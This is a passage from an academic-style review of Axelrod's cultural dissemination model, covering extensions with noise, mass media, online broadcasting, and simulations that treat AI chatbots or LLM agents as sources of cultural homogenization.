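Their remedy also assumes, as Axelrod's model does, that cultural differences are all-or-nothing. Some, such as the usual age of marriage, are matters of degree. In *What sustains cultural diversity and what undermines it?*, they had found that a single feature of this kind is enough to bring Axelrod's model to one culture, even without noise. They left open whether influence from several neighbours would prevent this.

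Others have tried to protect diversity by making homophily stronger. In their draft, Flache and Macy also found that diversity withstands noise if agents ignore anyone whose similarity to them is below about 0.4. But at that threshold, agents with random cultures rarely interact, so much of the diversity is left over from the start. De Sanctis and Galla (2007), in *Effects of noise and confidence thresholds in nominal and metric Axelrod dynamics*, found that such thresholds change the quantitative results, but noise still switches a finite population between order and disorder.

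Centola, González-Avella and colleagues, in *Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups*, let agents drop a neighbour with whom they share nothing and link to a random stranger. With F = 3, q = 100 and 1,024 agents, the network broke up into separate groups, each with its own culture. These groups survived noise that reduced a fixed grid to one culture. Noise can't reconnect them, because an agent replaces a neighbour only when they share nothing, and random changes would have to affect every feature before copying reversed any of the changes. But the freedom to change contacts makes convergence easier when there are fewer traits. With q = 20 and no noise, the fixed grid stayed diverse while the changing network ended in one culture.

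### A message that everyone hears

In his 1995 notes, Axelrod also asked to what extent a message broadcast to everyone would make a varied population uniform. Physicists model the broadcast as a media field, a fixed culture that every agent can interact with as if it were an additional neighbour. In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* (2005), González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci reported that a strong message makes the population more diverse.

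In a version of Axelrod's model with a mass media message, the active agent interacts with the message with probability p and with one of its neighbours otherwise. Axelrod's rule applies in both cases. The simulations used a 50 by 50 grid with F = 10 and q = 35. Without a message, these settings lead to a single culture. With a weak message (p = 0.005), everyone adopted the message's culture. Once p exceeded about 0.05, the population split into many regions, and their number rose with p.

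Peres and Fontanari (2009), in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, showed that thresholds like 0.05 exist only because the simulated grids are small, so even a weak message can break up uniformity on a large enough grid. They used F = q = 5, for which the threshold had seemed to be about 0.03. At p = 0.01, grids of up to 600 by 600 sites looked uniform, but grids larger than 1,000 by 1,000 broke up. For weak messages, the number of regions per site on a very large grid is about 260p^4.38. At p = 0.01 that is about one region for every two million sites, too few to show up on a small grid.

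Two years later, Peres and Fontanari offered an explanation in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (2011). They began with the extreme case in which agents listen only to the message (p = 1). Agents who share at least one trait with the message eventually adopt all of it, while those who share none never change. In a random starting population, the share of agents with no trait in common with the message is (1 − 1/q)^F, or about a third for F = q = 5. This is also the chance that two neighbours start with nothing in common. The message can influence these agents only after they pick up one of its traits from a neighbour, and agents listen to their neighbours more often when the message is weaker.

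Neighbours can do this only until they have adopted the whole message. They then have nothing in common with the people it can't reach, and the border between them freezes. A strong message converts the neighbours quickly and so leaves isolated people behind. Consistent with this, González-Avella and colleagues observed that populations freeze much sooner under a strong message.

"More diverse" here means only that there are more regions. With F = q = 5, the largest region always had the culture of the message and was bigger than all the others combined. The other regions had about three sites each. At p = 0.01, only about one agent in a million was outside the largest region, according to Peres and Fontanari's figures. A weak message therefore breaks up monoculture in a technical sense, but almost everybody agrees with it. The effect can be much larger when there are more traits. For F =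 10 and q = 35, the formula implies that a message acting alone would convert only 25% of the population, because the rest would be out of reach.

A message can also reduce diversity in a population that would otherwise be diverse. Peres and Fontanari (2012), in *Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics*, studied the case F = 2 and q = 8. Without a message, a very large grid froze with 0.425 regions per site. A very weak message lowered this to 0.36, because it dissolved some borders, and a very strong one raised it to 0.53. The message did not produce a single culture at any strength, contrary to an earlier claim that an extremely weak message would.

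All these results depend on the rule that a message can't influence people who share nothing with it. Mazzitello, Candia and Dossetti, in *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift*, dropped this rule. An agent that shares k of its F features with the message responds to it with probability

(k + 1)/(F + 1).

With F = 10, even someone who shares nothing with the message has a one in eleven chance of responding. The message can therefore change anyone who differs from it, so without noise a finite population must end up identical to the message. Mazzitello and colleagues included noise and found that the message still produced order. On a 50 by 50 grid, a noise rate of 0.001 kept the population fragmented when there was no message, but a strong enough message led most agents to adopt its culture. The number of traits made little difference.

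Strengthening a uniform message makes Axelrod's population more uniform if the message can influence people who have nothing in common with it. Otherwise, strengthening it divides the population, because more people don't adopt it.

Mazzitello and colleagues compared their version of the model with the effects of a Brazilian campaign that promoted vasectomy through television, radio, flyers and an electronic billboard. Over two years, the monthly number of vasectomies at a major clinic in São Paulo rose steeply during the campaign and fell steadily afterwards. In the simulation, the largest region grew when they switched the message on and shrank when they switched it off.

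The two curves match well, but this is weak evidence for the model. Mazzitello and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the parameters and scales arbitrarily, including the 500 rounds of simulation that stand for a month. Many other models would also predict a response that grows during a campaign and fades afterwards. The curves also measure different things. The simulated curve falls because agents who had adopted the message later lose some of its traits, whereas the clinic's numbers fell because fewer new patients came.

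## What does the model suggest about AI and the homogenization of opinion?

In 1997 Axelrod considered the effects of electronic communication, which would let people choose their contacts regardless of where they lived. If it linked people at random, he expected them to become much more alike over time. But he thought it more likely that they would seek out people who already resembled them, which could increase both local convergence and global polarization. "Local" would then refer to like-minded groups instead of neighbouring places.

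In the experiments with random pairing, most runs ended in a single culture, which supports the first half of this forecast. Axelrod did not simulate the second half. Centola and colleagues let agents replace their contacts, and their results support the second half only when there are enough traits.

A post online also reaches many people at once, unlike a conversation in a village. In *Opinion Dynamics in Online Social Media*, Keijzer (2022) changed Axelrod's rule only in this respect, in work with Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache that first appeared in 2018. The active agent sends one trait to all its neighbours, and each neighbour adopts it with a probability equal to its similarity to the sender.

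Keijzer's example has four agents with three features: colour, shape and letter. Three agents have the same colour and letter, but one of them, the sender, has a different shape from the other two. The fourth agent shares only its shape with those two and nothing with the sender. If only one of the two adopts the sender's shape, the fourth agent still shares a trait with the other. If both adopt it at once, the fourth agent has nothing in common with anybody and can no longer interact. Each of the two is two-thirds similar to the sender, so a single post has a 4/9 chance (2/3 × 2/3) of isolating the fourth agent. Under Axelrod's rule, isolating it takes at least two steps, and it may influence another agent in between.

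Keijzer calculated the outcomes for groups of four and simulated larger networks. In both cases, sending to many neighbours at once left more agents isolated, even though it produced more acts of influence.

Having a small number of very influential senders doesn't guarantee uniformity. *Success-Driven User Activity Contributes to Online Polarization* (Horn, Banisch and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent more likely to be the next sender whenever it passes on a trait. A few agents came to dominate, and the population split into distinct groups even when everyone could interact with everyone, a setting in which Axelrod's rule usually leads to one culture.

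### Two ways to add an AI system

Axelrod's model could represent an AI system as a single message sent to everyone or as a partner that adapts to each user. The predictions that follow are inferences from Axelrod's rule, not findings about real AI systems.

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answers would act like a media field. Under Axelrod's rule, such a field can't directly influence people who share no traits with it. If each feature has five possible traits, about a third of a random population initially shares none with the field when there are five features, but only about 1% when there are twenty. So if people have many features, and a chatbot shares at least a few traits with almost everyone, one message could make nearly the whole population uniform.

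A chatbot that adapts to its users can interact with all of them. In Bravo's frozen row of six agents, the three on the left have culture 01234 and the three on the right have 56789. Suppose we add an assistant that matches each user on the last four features but always has trait 0 on the first. It is 80% similar to the users on the right, who eventually adopt the 0 and become 06789. They then share a trait with the agents on the left, so neighbors across the border can interact.

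Once everybody has the 0 on that feature, no other trait remains to be copied, so two neighbours can never again be completely different. The population can then freeze only when all six agents are identical. The assistant had a fixed position on just one feature, but copying between people removes the differences on the other four as well. The same is true of any finite population in which chains of contacts connect everybody, as long as the assistant matches each user on at least one feature and gives everyone the same trait on at least one other.

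An assistant that matched each user on every feature would have no such effect. It would have nothing to pass on, so existing borders would remain. Personalization therefore prevents homogenization in the model only if it is complete. Partial personalization homogenizes more than a uniform message does, because it lets the assistant influence people whom the message could not. This assumes that people respond to an assistant that imitates them as they would to a person who really resembles them.

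### Simulations with AI as a source

Keijzer has also programmed a version of Axelrod's model with a social bot, an automated account that sends traits but never changes its own. Liang and Ma (2024) treated large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same way in *生成式人工智能实践下的社会观念分化探析*, a study of how generative AI affects divisions in social views. They kept Axelrod's 10 by 10 grid and his rule, which they also used to model how the language models influenced their users.

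The simulations varied how many agents used language models, how many different language models they used, and when the models were introduced, among other settings. Without language models, all 160 runs froze, with a median of one surviving culture. With them, 57% of the 19,200 runs were still changing after 5,000 rounds, with a median of 12 cultures, while the runs that froze had a median of four.

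Differences between the language models mattered most. Liang and Ma's regression implies that each additional kind of language model cut the odds of freezing by about 80%. Axelrod's rule may explain why. Suppose two neighbours have each adopted the whole culture of a different language model. If the two language models share some traits but not all, the neighbours keep copying traits from each other and then from the language models again. Many of the unfinished runs may therefore never settle.

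In the runs that froze, wider use of language models increased the number of cultures, although Liang and Ma had expected it to reduce the number. They attribute the increase to users blocking the paths of influence between non-users. The number fell again when adoption approached 100%.

They also found fewer cultures when they introduced the language models later, and they take this as a sign that AI can bring established groups closer together. A simpler explanation is that the agents had more time to converge before the language models were introduced, since at least half the runs without any language model ended in one culture.

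Liang and Ma conclude that rules that make language models more alike, such as China's 2023 regulation of generative AI, could promote consensus. They also warn that similar language models might enclose a whole society in one "information cocoon", in which people encounter only views like their own.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Culture*, Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues (2024) compared national with global AI systems. They describe culture as beliefs that people select, modify and pass on, a broader process than Axelrod's copying. In their simulations, less globalized AI helped preserve diversity in the short run but risked eliminating it in the long run. The risk was greater when people and AI systems drew less on each other's beliefs. Giving each country its own AI system may therefore only postpone homogenization. In Liang and Ma's simulations, by contrast,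 differences between language models sustained disagreement until the runs ended.

Neither of the next two models uses Axelrod's rule. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) describes a model in which a platform predicts people's opinions. The predictions influence those opinions, people also influence one another, and their new opinions become training data for the next predictions. In this model, even perfectly accurate predictions make opinions more uniform and can produce consensus in networks where older models predict lasting disagreement.

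This seems to contradict the conclusion that an assistant identical to its user has no effect, but people change their minds differently in the two models. In Axelrod's model, someone who meets an identical partner has nothing to copy. In the Tübingen model, other people shift a person's opinion, and predictions based on the shifted opinion then reinforce the change. The platform also links strangers by using one person's data to make predictions for another. For example, someone who buys a laptop after viewing five products can affect what the platform recommends to a stranger who views the same five.

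Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, ask what a loss of variety would do to progress. They build on a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which people try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, and the next generation learns from them. On average, copying costs an amount α in skill, while β measures how widely the results vary. If all N people learn from the best among them, the highest skill rises per generation by an average of about

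β(ln N + 0.58) − α.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both α and β. In their main comparison, people who use AI as a complement, for advice on work they do themselves, have a 20% lower α and a 5% lower β. People who use it as a substitute, to do most of the work, have half the α and half the β. According to the formula, progress is half as fast if everyone uses AI as a substitute. In the simulations, substitute users were ahead at first, but complement users overtook them after 18 generations.

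Substitution still spread when individuals copied the AI habits of more skilled people, because its immediate results were better. Using AI as a complement could prevail only when people learned mostly within their own group, so that groups with more variety could outperform the others. The simulations show the harm a loss of variety could do, but they are not evidence that AI reduces variety, because Zhong and colleagues built that effect into the model.

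### Language models in place of the agents

Researchers have also replaced Axelrod's copying rule with language models acting as the agents. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *YuLan-OneSim*, placed 100 such agents on a 10 by 10 grid, gave them five features with five possible traits each, and let them interact for 100 rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, used the same grid, features and number of rounds to test S-Researcher, a platform that designs and analyses simulations automatically. Both papers report that neighbours became more alike while many cultures survived, and present this as reproducing Axelrod's result.

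With these settings, however, Axelrod's rule left an average of 1.0 regions. If the language-model agents had preserved many cultures permanently, they would not have reproduced his result. The evidence suggests that the runs stopped too early.

The 2025 simulation had 35 to 40 regions towards the end. The population had not frozen, because the average similarity of neighbours, which had passed 50% by round 60, was still rising, and regions continued to merge and split.

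The 2026 simulation ended with about 65 cultures among 100 agents. At most about a third of neighbouring pairs could have been identical, even if all the agents who shared a culture with someone else formed one compact block. Half of all neighbouring pairs shared at least three of their five traits, so at least one pair in six was similar but not identical and could still have interacted under Axelrod's rule.

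One hundred rounds is also a very short run. Axelrod's sample run on a grid of this size needed about 800 activations per site. In a separate speed test of YuLan-OneSim, each agent generated about three events per round. Even at that rate, 100 rounds would give each agent only about 300 events. The comparison is rough, because Axelrod's run had more traits and a language-model agent may change more than one trait in a conversation.

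None of this proves that the agents would have reached a single culture, since language models don't necessarily follow Axelrod's rule. Longer runs could show whether they would, especially if compared with a control group of ordinary Axelrod agents stopped after the same number of rounds.

It is also unclear what such a reproduction would prove. The 2026 paper attributes the pattern to the language models' reasoning rather than to fixed rules, but the experimental design already made similar neighbours more likely to interact. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, warn that language models may repeat what they learned in training instead of generating social dynamics afresh. S-Researcher's automatically written report named Axelrod's theory, so the expected result was available to at least the language model that wrote it.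 Larooij and Törnberg also found that many studies of this kind judge their simulations only by whether they seem believable.

Across experiments by Wang and colleagues, language-model agents' responses also had 20 to 300 times less variability than those of humans. Such agents could make a population look more uniform than a human one.

Groups of different language models may also adopt some members' conventions more often than others'. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, studied this with a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and gradually settle on a common label. They mixed 24 agents from a large, a medium and a small language model of the same family. Each model's agents started with a different meaningless five-letter label, so no label was better than another.

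In all seven families of language models, the most capable model's label won most often. In the four families tested with equal numbers of just two models, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of trials. When three models of similar size from different families competed, the wins were split more evenly, at 39%, 36% and 25%.

Minegishi and colleagues trace this to how strongly an agent favours the label it has heard most often. Larger language models favour that label more strongly, so they keep their own label for longer while smaller models switch. In Axelrod's row of dialects, by contrast, the outcome depended only on the dialects' starting positions and chance. If people or AI systems respond more strongly to some sources than to others, convergence depends less on chance and tends towards the conventions of the most influential source.

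### Uniform wording and uniform opinion

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews the evidence on people, which is clearest for wording. When language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more alike in their complexity, and it became harder to infer the author's age, gender, personality or political affiliation. This shows that people's writing becomes more similar, but their opinions may differ as much as before.

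In experiments on creative tasks, participants who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but their ideas were more similar from person to person. This similarity doesn't imply agreement, since two people can suggest the same plot for a story and disagree about politics.

The most direct evidence on opinion comes from an experiment in which people wrote about social media with help from a language model designed to favour either a positive or a negative view. Participants tended to adopt that view in their texts, and their own opinions moved in the same direction in a survey afterwards. This shows that a biased writing assistant can influence opinion, but not that ordinary assistants make a population's opinions more uniform. That would also depend on whether assistants push different people towards the same views and whether the change lasts.

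Sourati and colleagues mostly report the direction of these effects, not their size. They also note that no long-term studies exist of how relying on language models affects people's thinking. The existing experiments therefore can't show whether small changes add up over years, as they do in Axelrod's model, or fade.

In research covered by the review, GPT-3.5, an older language model, was asked questions about values and morality 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures and were closest to those typical of rich Western democracies. A language model with such a narrow range of answers resembles a single message sent to everybody, but that range does not measure what its users believe.

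AI can also make texts more varied. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) used 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022 to simulate the arrival of AI agents that imitate existing articles, and measured how much articles on the same topic differed in meaning. Danish coverage was already fairly uniform because many outlets used material from news agencies. Instructing each AI agent to rewrite a single article made this coverage more diverse, but the same instructions reduced diversity in a more varied news environment. Both results held for three language models.

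With the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, every type of instruction except a request for minimal edits increased the diversity of the actual Danish coverage. But the model's rewrites left out named people, places and organizations more than twice as often as human adaptations of the same sources did. So even a correct measurement of textual diversity may reveal little about the range of information or opinion available to readers.

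Axelrod's model suggests one way uniform wording could lead to uniform opinion. If writing style is a cultural feature and everyone adopts the same style, then everyone has something in common, and people who previously ignored each other can begin to copy each other's opinions. But the model gives every feature equal weight. Readers who recognize the shared style as a chatbot's may not take it as a sign that the writer is like them, and disagreements about politics or religion may matter far more to them than similar prose.
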